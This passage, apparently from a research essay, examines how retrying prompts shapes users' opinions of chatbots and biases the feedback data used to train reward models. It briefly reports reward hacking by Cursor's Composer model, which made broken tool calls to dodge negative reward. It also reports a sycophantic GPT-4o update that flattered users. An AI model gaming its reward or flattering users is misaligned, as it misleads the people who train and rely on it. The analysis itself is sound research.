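Ownership correlated more strongly with mental demand (0.50) than with prompt length (0.28). One participant reported "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it", which closely matches the definition of effort justification. In a second experiment with 30 people, AI suggestions raised the median prompt to about 150 words in both effortful conditions, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment.

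These results fit the idea that effort itself creates attachment, but they don't establish it. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice or growing interest in the task may have raised the later ratings. People who wrote more to avoid the slider also contributed more to the story, so they had good reason to feel it was theirs.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg, 2026) describes three studies in which 651 people recalled one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They felt less attached to the AI-assisted work. On average, the 250 people in the second study rated the AI-assisted work 3.92 out of 7 for how much love it contained, and the work they had made alone 5.60. The averages for effort were 3.86 and 5.39, and for quality 4.92 and 5.38.

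Carson and colleagues say they ruled out effort justification, because the differences in love and authenticity remained after they controlled for effort. But the difference in quality disappeared, so effort justification could still explain the quality ratings, which come closest to a judgment of competence. People may instead have worked harder on the pieces that were going well. The studies didn't compare many prompts with few, so they give only indirect evidence about retrying.

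### The answer, the user's skill and the model

Effort spent on prompting could change a user's opinion of the answer, of their own skill or of the model. Nearly all of these results are about the answer or the user. Joshi and Vogel measured attachment to a story, and Carson and colleagues asked people about the finished work and how they felt while making it.

Maier and colleagues asked people about the chatbot, including how useful it was and how much they enjoyed it. Average ratings were highest when the model asked questions, the condition that also had the highest workload. This is the closest thing to evidence that effort improves people's opinion of a model, but it is weak. The paper reports no significance test for the pattern, and people in this condition also produced better ideas than those with the ordinary chatbot, so they may have rated the model higher because they noticed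 that the questions helped.

Users can think better of an answer without thinking better of the model. A user who is proud of a report that took six prompts may think they got good work out of a mediocre tool. Users can also reduce any dissonance by deciding that the session wasn't that long, or by blaming their own prompts, as some of the students who used Copilot did. The theory of effort justification doesn't specify which of these beliefs will change.

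The original initiation experiment is a rough comparison, in which the dull discussion corresponds to the answer and its speakers to the model. Women who took the severe test rated the discussion about 1.8 points per scale higher than women who took the mild one. They rated the speakers about 1.1 points higher, but that difference was not significant at the 5% level. Aronson and Mills suggested that the women had less need to change their view of the speakers because the discussion had disappointed them, rather than the speakers. By analogy, effort spent on prompting might raise a user's opinion of the answer more than their opinion of the model.

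### Many tries as a sign of a weak model

The embarrassing test gave the women no information about how good the group was. Retries do give users information about the model, because each one follows an answer they rejected. Suppose a user thinks a model is equally likely to be a strong one that succeeds on 70% of attempts at a certain kind of task or a weak one that succeeds on 30%. If the first good answer comes on try n, the probability that the model is the strong one is

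0.7 × 0.3^(n−1) / (0.7 × 0.3^(n−1) + 0.3 × 0.7^(n−1))

| Try that succeeded | Chance that the model is the strong one | Expected success rate on the next task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 30% | 42% |
| 4 | 16% | 36% |
| 5 | 7% | 33% |

A sensible user should therefore think less of a model the more attempts it needs to succeed. Their opinion should fall less if the task may have been unusually hard, since the difficulty could explain some of the failures.

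Irritation could lower the user's opinion of the model further. *The unpleasantness of thinking*, a meta-analysis of 170 studies with 4,670 people, found a strong association between mental effort and negative feelings. It does not show that people blame their tools for those feelings, but a tired user might. Longer conversations with chatbots also tend to have more reported failures, though a hard task can cause both the length and the failures.

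For the same reason, comparing people who retried a lot with people who retried little cannot show whether effort justification occurs, because the first group both worked harder and saw more failures. An experiment would have to vary effort and failures separately. Participants could see fixed sequences of answers in which the good one comes on either the second or the fifth try. For each retry, half would press a button and half would hold it down for a minute, as in Joshi and Vogel's experiments. Everyone would then predict how many of 20 new tasks the model would get right on its first attempt, with a bonus for accuracy. They would also rate the final answer and their own skill separately.

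If people treat failures as evidence of a weak model, they should predict fewer successes when the good answer came on the fifth try. If effort justification also affects their opinion of the model, people who held the button should predict more successes than people who pressed it, even though both groups saw the same answers. If they predict fewer, that would suggest irritation matters more. Having people hold a button is a better test than having them rewrite the prompt, because people who rewrite it might credit their new wording for the success.

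Participants would need to agree to the tedious version before starting, since dissonance theory predicts the effect only when people choose freely. Letting them quit halfway would spoil the comparison, because the people who stayed might be the ones who liked the model to begin with. The researchers would need about 175 people in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations at the 5% significance level.

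Both effects could be real. In the table, the expected success rate is 17 points lower when success comes on the fifth try instead of the second. If effort raised people's predictions by five points, people who needed five tries would still expect less of the model than people who needed two, but they would overestimate its success rate by five points.

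## What unpredictable success does to persistence and belief

A user who retries cannot tell in advance whether the next answer will be good. Since the 1930s, psychologists have studied how unpredictable rewards affect behaviour, and their work underlies the popular comparison of chatbots with slot machines. This research explains fairly well why people keep trying, but there is much less evidence that unpredictable success changes people's judgments of a model's competence.

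### Schedules of reinforcement

In behavioural psychology, a reinforcer is anything that makes the behaviour just before it more frequent, such as food for a hungry pigeon. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule for which responses earn the reward. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, recorded about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons pecking a key. These are four of their schedules:

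| Schedule | Which responses earn a reward | Closest case in prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Every response | A model that always succeeds |
| Fixed-ratio | Every hundredth response, for example | None |
| Variable-ratio | One in a hundred on average, for example, but after an unpredictable number each time | A model that sometimes succeeds |
| Extinction | None | A task the model cannot do |

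A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts puts the user on roughly a variable-ratio schedule, with an average of 3.3 attempts per success. But tasks the model can't do put the user on an extinction schedule. After a few failures, the user can't tell which schedule they are on.

### Why people are slower to quit after patchy rewards

Behaviour rewarded only some of the time tends to last longer once the rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect.

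In one experiment, 24 students in Israel each chose 200 times between two buttons, earning money for points. One button always paid 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the other button paid 9 on average. Some students got exactly 9 each time, while others got 17 half the time and 1 the other half. For the last 100 choices, it paid everyone only 1 point.

| Payment from the second button at first | Chose it while it paid well | Chose it after it stopped | Chose it overall |
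|---|---|---|---|
| Always 9 | 92% | 3% | 48% |
| 17 or 1 at random | 68% | 6% | 36% |

Students with unpredictable payments were only slightly slower to give up the button, perhaps because the screen also showed what the other button would have paid. Unpredictability had a much larger effect while the button still paid well, putting many students off it. In a follow-up where the first button paid only 2 points, students with unpredictable payments chose the second button more often overall (58%, compared with 51%).

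By analogy, how long people stick with an unreliable model should depend on their alternatives. Someone who can write an email in two minutes has little reason to keep prompting a model for one, while someone who can't program may keep asking for working code.

Psychologists have proposed several explanations for the extinction effect. The textbook chapter *Resistance to Extinction* describes discrimination theory, in which a person or animal quits after recognizing that rewards have stopped. That takes longer if failures were already common. In Abram Amsel's frustration theory, animals learn to keep responding while frustrated because frustration often came before a reward. In John Capaldi's sequential theory, animals learn that a run of failures tends to end in a reward.

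The students' choices fit the sequential theory fairly well. Those with unpredictable payments would have seen about six runs of four bad results in the first 100 choices, and a good result followed about half of them. Students who always got 9 points saw no such runs. Selective retry gives users a similar experience to unpredictable payments, since every successful session that starts badly is a run of failures followed by a success.

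### When it makes sense to keep trying

Some of this persistence is sound reasoning. Suppose a user thinks there is an even chance that a model has stopped being able to do a task, perhaps because of an update. If its usual success rate was p and attempts are independent, the probability that it can still do the task after n failures in a row is

(1 − p)^n / ((1 − p)^n + 1)

The 1 in the denominator is the chance of n failures if the model can no longer do the task. If the model used to succeed 30% of the time, five failures leave a 14% chance that it still can. If it used to succeed 95% of the time, two failures leave a 0.25% chance.

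| Usual success rate | Failures in a row that bring the chance below 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 3 |
| 95% | 1 |

Even odds of a breakdown are unusually high. If the user starts out 99% sure that the model still works, it takes 13 failures in a row to make a breakdown the likelier explanation at a usual success rate of 30%, but only two at 95%. (If the failures all come from one request, that request may simply be hard. A better test is a request that the model used to handle.)

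Partial declines are even harder to notice. If a model's success rate falls from 30% to 20%, a user would need about 290 attempts before the change and 290 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rate falls from 90% to 60%, which is the same proportional loss, about 32 attempts before and 32 after are enough. People who use an unreliable model may therefore keep overrating it long after it gets worse. They may also fail to notice an improvement, since a rise from 20% to 30% is just as hard to detect.

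### Persistence without belief

People sometimes persist much longer than this kind of reasoning justifies. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) had students play a simple gambling game in which each play cost five cents and about one in five won 40 cents. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Many of the 178 students who got that far played more than 100 more times and lost money they had already won. Even a player who had been 99% sure that the game would keep paying should have put the chance that it still would below 5% after 34 straight losses.

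These students may have thought that a win was due, or they may have had nothing better to do until the session ended. The number of plays can't show which. People can persist at something they expect to fail at if trying takes little effort or if they want to make up for earlier losses.

Behaviour and expectation can even move in opposite directions. In a pair of experiments on blinking, a puff of air to the eye followed a signal on some trials, chosen at random. After several puffs in a row, people expected the next one less, and after several signals without a puff, they expected it more. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a random process will soon even itself out. Yet they blinked at the signal more often after a run of puffs and less often after a run without them.

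Belief and behaviour are probably more closely linked in prompting than in blinking, because retrying is usually deliberate and blinking is a reflex. Still, users could get into the habit of pressing "regenerate" without thinking any better of the model. The gambler's fallacy could also make a user feel, after four failures, that a good answer is due, even though the failures are a sign that the request is hard.

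A gambling experiment shows why persistence after failure is difficult to interpret. For *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product* (2025), Newall, Hayes and colleagues gave 990 British people who play online slots a £5 bonus, which they could keep or bet at 30p a spin. Players quit more readily after a win than after a loss, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Those who continued after a loss may have expected their luck to turn or only wanted their money back. Persistence is even harder to interpret in prompting, because a user who gets a good answer has finished the task and has no reason to continue.

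No published study seems to have varied how often a chatbot succeeds and then measured how long people keep retrying, or how often they expect it to succeed afterwards. Applying the extinction effect to prompting is therefore an inference from experiments with animals, button-pressing tasks and gambling games.

### What gambling does to estimates of winning

Free trial versions of slot machines on gambling websites often pay out more than the real games. To study how this affects players, Lalande, Emond and Bélanger (2020), in *Return Rates of Online Slot Machines in Trial Mode Influence Players' Errors*, randomly assigned 70 students to one of two simulated slot machines, which they played for ten minutes. One machine paid back an average of 92 cents per dollar bet, and the other paid back $1.80. Students estimated the chances of various results before and after playing.

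| Estimated chance | 92% return: before | 92% return: after | 180% return: before | 180% return: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 14.7% | 13.5% | 19.4% | 23.7% |
| Neither winning nor losing | 20.0% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 28.9% |
| Losing | 75.1% | 78.0% | 79.7% | 71.7% |

After playing the generous machine, students thought they were less likely to lose and more likely to break even. Their estimates of winning also rose, but the change just missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). Their agreement with irrational beliefs, such as the idea that a machine is due to pay out if it hasn't for a while, did not change significantly. Only two of the 35 students in each group wanted to continue, so the generous machine did not make them keener to play. Their beliefs about the odds therefore changed without any sign of greater persistence, the reverse of what might have happened in the game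 where the wins stopped.

The changes were modest, and the study was smaller than planned. Students whose machine had paid back almost twice what they bet still estimated the chance of losing at 72%. That may have been sensible, since at least some of the questions were about gaming machines in general, and the machine they played might not have been typical.

The experiment also did not test unpredictability, because wins came at the same moments in both groups and were only larger in one. If the result carries over to prompting, one extremely useful answer could raise a user's estimate of how often a model succeeds, even if the model succeeds no more often.

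Losses disguised as wins may be more relevant to judgments of competence. Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once, and they play winning sounds even if the payout is smaller than the bet, such as 30 credits back on a bet of 75. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 51 studies and found that people who see more of these disguised losses tend to overestimate how much they are winning, which seems to be due to the sounds and animations.

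A wrong answer that looks right could have a similar effect. The imaginary user in an earlier section accepted 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If the model were right 30% of the time, this user would accept 42.5% of first answers. A user who counted every accepted answer as a success would overrate the model by 12.5 percentage points, even if they never retried.

### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that resembles a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a slot machine. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses keep people gambling, and the idea is still popular. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the claim that people play longest when 30% of spins are near misses. *Gambling and virtual reality* attributes the effect to higher expectations of winning.

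The evidence for the 30% figure is weak. It comes from an experiment by Kassinove and Schare (2001), in which near misses made up 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. After both wins and near misses stopped, the groups played another 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 times on average, respectively. Pisklak and colleagues point out that the results varied so much, especially in the 30% group, that the averages may be misleading. Other researchers later tried to repeat the finding in three experiments and found an effect in only one, where people persisted most after 66% near misses. In another frequently cited study, a near miss came before every win, so near misses correctly predicted a win on the next spin 75% of the time.

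Pisklak and colleagues also ran their own tests. In the game where the wins stopped, some students saw near misses in place of the wins and others saw clear losses, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they played. Pigeons did not persist significantly longer with near misses either.

Other effects of near misses have replicated better. Palmer (2022), in *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling*, found that people were more motivated to continue, played faster, and bet more on the next spin after a near miss than after a clear loss. But they found near misses more pleasant than clear losses, the opposite of the original study's finding.

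Few studies have measured how near misses affect beliefs, and the results are mixed. In the review by Barton and colleagues, two studies found that players reported more wins after seeing near misses, while another found that near misses did not raise expectations of winning. The evidence that near misses make people want another spin is therefore stronger than the evidence that they make people expect to win it.

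An almost correct answer from a chatbot can be useful evidence, unlike a near miss on a slot machine. Pisklak and colleagues make a similar point about basketball, where a shot that almost goes in helps a beginner adjust the next one. If a program passes nine out of ten tests, the model that wrote it can probably do most of the task, and giving it the error message from the failed test may be enough to fix the rest. A user would be right to think better of this model than of one whose program fails every test.

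### How far the slot-machine comparison holds

Programmers often compare prompting with gambling. Hilton (2026), who teaches programming, describes in *Slot Machine Programming and the Hidden Curriculum* a student who was stuck on an assignment and, when asked what they had tried, answered Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Hilton calls this habit of reusing a prompt and hoping for a better answer "slot machine programming". His main worry is that students aren't learning to break problems down, and he does not say that they overrate the models.

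Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, compares judging a model by one good result to a gambler's belief in lucky socks, a comparison he credits to WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg. Luu tested "caveman mode", a tool that makes models answer very tersely and is supposed to save money. After two runs of one task, the average cost was about $12 with the tool and $40 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $18 and $24, and on two other tasks the tool seemed to make the results worse.

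His measurements also show how little users can learn about a model from one run. On a task of speeding up a program, the best and worst combinations of GPT model and settings differed by 0.069 in average speed-up, where 1 means no change. Repeated runs of GPT-5.5 with the same settings had a standard deviation of 0.075. If all the combinations vary that much and the results follow a normal distribution, the worst would beat the best about a quarter of the time when each is run once. These stories and measurements illustrate how users could misjudge models, but they don't show how often this happens.

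Unlike a slot machine, a good chatbot nearly always works on many everyday tasks. This is close to continuous reinforcement, so users should be quick to notice if it stops working. The slot machine comparison fits better for tasks at the limit of a model's ability, such as the 48 Leipzig questions that GPT-5.5 answered correctly only some of the time.

Users also have more influence over the outcome than gamblers do, at least when they give the model something it lacked, so persisting with new information is often reasonable. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (Thomas, 2026) argues that generating large amounts of code that people may never read gives them a false sense of control. That is plausible mainly when users make small changes in wording.

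A good answer also has real value, whereas a slot machine that returns 92 cents per dollar costs players more the longer they play. Suppose a good answer would save 30 minutes and each attempt takes two. The user thinks there is an even chance that the model can do the task at all, and that if it can, each attempt has a 30% chance of success. The first attempt would save 0.5 × 0.3 × 30 = 4.5 minutes on average, which is more than the two minutes it takes. After three failures, another attempt would still save an average of 2.3 minutes, but after four it would save only 1.7. The user should therefore make up to four attempts and then stop. A user who makes ten is behaving more like a gambler in the last six.

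The slot machine comparison may understate how hard it is to check a chatbot's results. A slot player can see their exact balance after every spin, even when the machine has presented a loss as a win. According to Thomas, it often takes people hours, weeks or even months to find out whether AI-generated code is any good. She likens code that looks finished but contains hidden bugs to a loss disguised as a win. Thorough tests can reveal many of those bugs within minutes, but a user who can't check an answer may go on counting a wrong one as a success.

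## What retries do to human feedback data

Companies train chatbots partly on how people react to answers, so a user's retries can affect the model as well as the user's opinion of it. A developer might treat a retry as a sign of a bad answer, or assume that the answer a user kept was better than the one before it. Both assumptions are often right, but users decide which answers to retry and when to stop, so the data can have the same gaps as the users' experience.

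### How preferences train a model

Developers often begin by training a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. In the usual method, people see two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley–Terry formula links the scores r to the probability of each choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the formula best fits the recorded choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, or have it write several and show the user the highest-scoring one. A systematic error in the choices can therefore change how the chatbot behaves.

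Users mostly see a second answer because they disliked the first, whereas paid annotators judge a fixed set of answers and see the second either way. But users know what they need, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use its chatbot. User feedback can therefore reflect those priorities better than annotator feedback, even though retries make it a less representative sample.

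### When a regeneration counts as a rejection

The simplest approach is to label every regenerated answer as bad. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this at Chai, a company whose chatbots play friends and fictional characters. They defined the retry rate as the share of answers that users regenerated at least once. To train a reward model, they labelled regenerated answers 0 and all others 1. For each reply, the chatbot then wrote four candidates and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

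Irvine and colleagues compared this reward model with two others in a 30-day test on new users. The changes are relative to a chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
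| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Regenerations evidently contained information that conversation length did not, since avoiding them brought more users back. But people may return to a companion chatbot for reasons unrelated to competence, and the underlying model, GPT-J, is now very old. The labels also missed some dissatisfaction, because when a user left in disgust without pressing the regenerate button, the last answer was still labeled 1.

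The choice of signal can also affect a chatbot's tone. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) found that training for longer conversations could make a model unfriendly or confrontational, while training for positive reactions had the opposite effect.

How much a retry reveals about an answer's quality depends on why users retry. Suppose 60% of answers are good, and users retry 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Labeling every retried answer as bad would then be right 84% of the time. If users instead retried half of the good answers because they enjoy seeing alternatives, the label would be right only 52% of the time.

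MiniMax, which runs the role-play app Talkie, reports that its users behave somewhat like the second group. They press "regenerate" mostly at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they are looking for a perfect version of the scene. The company concludes that regenerating is not a pass-or-fail judgment, but it still trains on "regeneration patterns" after filtering them.

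Some regenerations involve no judgment of quality. In *Extend*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user complained of having to regenerate answers because of server errors. The user was then asked whether the new answer was better or worse, although the first attempt had shown only an error message.

### When the kept answer counts as the winner

A developer can also pair the answer a user kept with the one they discarded and record the kept answer as preferred. This assumes that the user could have kept either. According to a forum reply in *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ChatGPT's "Try again" button replaces the earlier answer. A user who liked the first answer better may then be left with the second.

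Re-prompting causes a further problem because the answers before and after it respond to different requests. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used a reward model to compare answers given before and after a complaint in conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats with many models. The reward model scored the later answer higher 58% of the time when given both the original request and the complaint, but 25% of the time when given the original request alone.

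The 25% figure does not mean that complaining made the answers worse, because the later answer may have been a fragment that made sense only as a reply to the complaint. But a developer who records the later answer as the better response to the original request would often teach the model something false. The 58% figure also suggests that many second answers failed to fix the problem, at least with the weak models in that collection. In WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the figure was 74%.

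### When users rate only the last answer

Ratings can favour whatever happens at the end of a session. Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would get a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji). About 0.1% of messages got one, and users often gave it to close a conversation warmly. The training data labelled every other message 0, so bad answers got the same label as good ones that nobody reacted to.

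When Han and colleagues gave this reward model enough weight in training, Love reactions rose by 28% in a live test. But heavy optimisation also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model had probably learned to associate Love reactions with goodbyes, although a goodbye doesn't make an answer better. If users rate only the final answer in a series of retries, a reward model could similarly learn to favour features of final answers, such as apologies for earlier mistakes.

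### Equal models that look unequal

Suppose models A and B each succeed on 40% of tasks. A user always starts with A and tries B only if A fails. Out of 100 tasks, A succeeds on 40. B gets the other 60 and succeeds on 24. So in the sessions with answers from both models, B wins 40% of the time and A never wins.

If the developer leaves out the 36 tasks on which both failed, B wins all 24 remaining comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula cannot fit a perfect record with any finite difference in scores, so B's score will keep rising for as long as training continues.

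The reason becomes clear if we imagine that both models had answered all 100 tasks, with independent results:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 16 | 24 |
| A fails | 24 | 36 |

The user's habit keeps the whole first row out of the data, including the 24 comparisons that A would have won. Every recorded choice is correct, since B's answer was better in each of those sessions, but it is a mistake to treat these choices as a fair sample. They can mislead even a reward model that isn't given the models' names. For example, if B uses more headings than A, training could reward headings.

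Comparing success rates per attempt works in this example, because 24 out of 60 is also 40%. But it fails if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose both models succeed on 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with 50 tasks of each kind. A fails on 15 easy tasks and 45 hard ones, and B then succeeds on 15 of those 60. Although the models are equally good, B's success rate is 25% to A's 40%, while B leads A 15 to 0 on the tasks both attempted.

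### A bonus for the later answer

The user in that example judged every answer correctly. Real users might also favour an answer because it came after a retry, perhaps because they worked for it or because it looks good next to a bad one. A bonus g in the Bradley–Terry formula can represent this:

P(later answer preferred) = exp(r_later + g) / (exp(r_later + g) + exp(r_earlier))

If two answers are equally good and the later one gets a bonus of g = 0.4, the user prefers it 60% of the time. This bonus is a hypothesis, and it could be negative if retrying irritates people.

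If B always comes second, the choices reveal only the sum of its real advantage and the bonus. If the order varies, the developer can separate the two. Suppose B wins 65% of comparisons when it comes second and 50% when it comes first. Converting these to differences in score gives

r_B − r_A + g = 0.62

r_B − r_A − g = 0

so both B's real advantage and the bonus are 0.31. Without the bonus, B would win about 58% of the time.

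This method works only if people see the second answer whether or not they liked the first. In ordinary retry data, the later answer wins most comparisons because the user had already rejected the earlier one. In the two-model example it won 24 to 0, so the method would estimate an infinite bonus even though the user had no bias.

The available evidence on g comes from evaluators who saw both answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), paid annotators preferred the second answer more often than the first by 5.1 percentage points. If ties are ignored, that corresponds to a g of about 0.1. Even this estimate may be too high, because stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

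*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of evaluation in several languages, showed evaluators a tenth of the pairs again in the opposite order. The evaluators gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. If there were no ties and 10% of verdicts changed, always in favour of the later answer, the later answer would win 55% of comparisons, for a g of 0.2. Some of the changes were probably random, so the real figure should be lower.

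A g of 0.4 therefore seems too high for the effect of order alone. But these evaluators had not asked for a second answer, waited for it or rewritten a prompt to get it. No study seems to have measured what retrying adds. Researchers could prepare two answers to each prompt and randomize their order. Every participant would see both, but half would see the second automatically and half would have to request it. If the later answer won 52.5% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second, about 680 choices in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

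### What conversation logs reveal

Researchers outside the large companies mostly study published conversations, where signs of dissatisfaction appear in users' next messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Re-attempts with feedback, in which the user refined the request or commented on the answer, made up 26.5% of the messages. Another 4.8% were re-attempts without feedback, which only repeated the request, and 1.3% were praise. The two kinds of re-attempt together made up 43% of messages after the first in each conversation.

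Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, also studied WildChat but classed only 17% of follow-up messages as negative. The figure is lower largely because the two papers define negative feedback differently. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives a request for more details as an example of dissatisfaction, whereas Peng and colleagues treat relevant follow-up questions as positive engagement. The same message could therefore count against an answer in one dataset and in favour of it in the other.

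The two projects also used the messages differently. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a model rewrote each criticised answer using the user's feedback, and training then favoured the rewrite over the original. This step excluded re-attempts without feedback because they didn't show what to change. The method still assumes that the original answer was at fault, though not that the last answer a user received was the best. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from a small Llama model, so training often penalised a different answer from the one the user had criticised.

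Most of the gain came from filtering out poor prompts and rewrites. The method raised scores by 23.4 points on a test based on real users' conversations and 17.7 points on standard tests with the filter, but by only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it.

Peng and colleagues trained a reward model on about 186,000 answers, labelled by how satisfied the user seemed in the next message. It matched or beat many conventional reward models on several benchmarks, so such data can be useful. But in 572 cases, a user had complained after the language model rightly refused a harmful request. Leaving those labels uncorrected cut the smaller reward model's accuracy at preferring proper refusals from 90.4% to 28.5%. Han and colleagues noticed a similar bias in their Love data, and filtering barely reduced it.

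Liu and colleagues were more pessimistic. Complaints and other feedback made up more than half of users' later messages and revealed a good deal about users. For example, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users praised models for complying with improper requests. But the feedback was an unreliable guide for training. This table shows results for two small models trained on WildChat data. MT-Bench consists of short questions, and WildBench of longer and harder ones.

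| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers, labelled by praise or complaint | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

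GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote all the new answers, so much of the improvement in the last three rows comes from imitating it. Comparing random prompts with prompts that led to complaints is more informative. If complaints showed where a model was weak, training on those prompts should have helped more than training on random ones. It did for Vicuna on the short questions, but not for Mistral, and random prompts did better for both models on WildBench. Taking the complaint into account helped on the short questions and hurt on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have taught the models to guess at unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear.

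Some of the noise came from the labelling, not the users. In conversations the researchers labelled fully by hand, their automatic classifier found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of what it flagged was feedback. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a better classifier and careful filtering can recover more, but they tested a reward model on other benchmarks, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

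### Correcting the data

The first remedy is to record every attempt, including the order of the answers, any changes to the prompt, and any technical errors. A case from the coding company Cursor shows what can happen when failures are left out of the data. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its Composer model on users' behaviour, such as whether they keep the model's edits or send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor can release a new version of the model every five hours.

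Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. Composer then began to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken calls as failures. A developer who drops answers that users rejected similarly removes failures from the data.

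Randomising the order of the models is another remedy. In the two-model example, if a coin toss decided which model went first, A and B would win equally often on average. Researchers already do this with hired evaluators. Randomising balances the advantage of going second, but the data would still lack comparisons for cases in which the first answer was good and the user stopped.

To recover those, the developer would have to show a second answer to some users who were happy with the first. Suppose the user in the example, who starts with A, also sees B's answer after a random 10% of A's successes. That adds four comparisons per 100 tasks, of which A wins 2.4 on average. Each added comparison represents ten similar cases, so the developer gives it a weight of ten, which brings A to 24 wins, the same as B. The method takes little of users' time, and the weights are exact because the developer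 set the 10% rate. None of the studies described here tested it on retries.

Weighting is harder if users decide when to give feedback, because the developer has to estimate how likely they were to give it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, using copying as an example of feedback. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where they would copy a good answer, so an answer that nobody copied may still have been good.

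Their method estimates both probabilities for each answer. Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking an answer and a 50% chance of copying it if they do. The chance that they don't copy it is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the chance that they like it but don't copy it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. An uncopied answer therefore has a 0.3/0.7, or 43%, chance of being one the user liked, and training uses that probability instead of counting the answer as a definite failure.

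Wang and colleagues tested this on three datasets of rated answers by hiding some of the positive ratings. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true ratings that each reward model explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all answers without feedback as bad | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Also weight by the chance of feedback | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
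| Estimate both probabilities | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone did little because it still treated silence as dislike. The full method did much better, but Wang and colleagues generated the missing feedback using the same assumption their method relies on, so the method may work less well with real users. To adapt it to retries, a developer would have to model why people retry, including their patience, the effort a retry takes and whether they enjoy seeing alternatives. MiniMax says it applies "causal denoising" to its user signals before training but gives no measurements of how well this works.

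Even perfectly corrected data would measure what users like, which may not be what is accurate or good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the likely causes. The company believes the update as a whole weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. That account concerns ratings, but the same could happen with retries, since a model that agrees with its users might get fewer retries without being right more often.

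## What retries do to evaluations that rely on users' reports

Developers train models on users' reactions, and others use those reactions to judge how good a model is. Companies ask employees how much time AI saves, websites rank models by users' votes, and people post their best and worst results online. These reports all leave out some attempts, which can make a model look better or worse than it is.

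### Satisfaction ratings

People usually give one rating to a whole conversation. If they reject four answers before getting a good one, those four count only as far as they lower that rating. Users who give up may not leave a rating, and then none of their attempts count.

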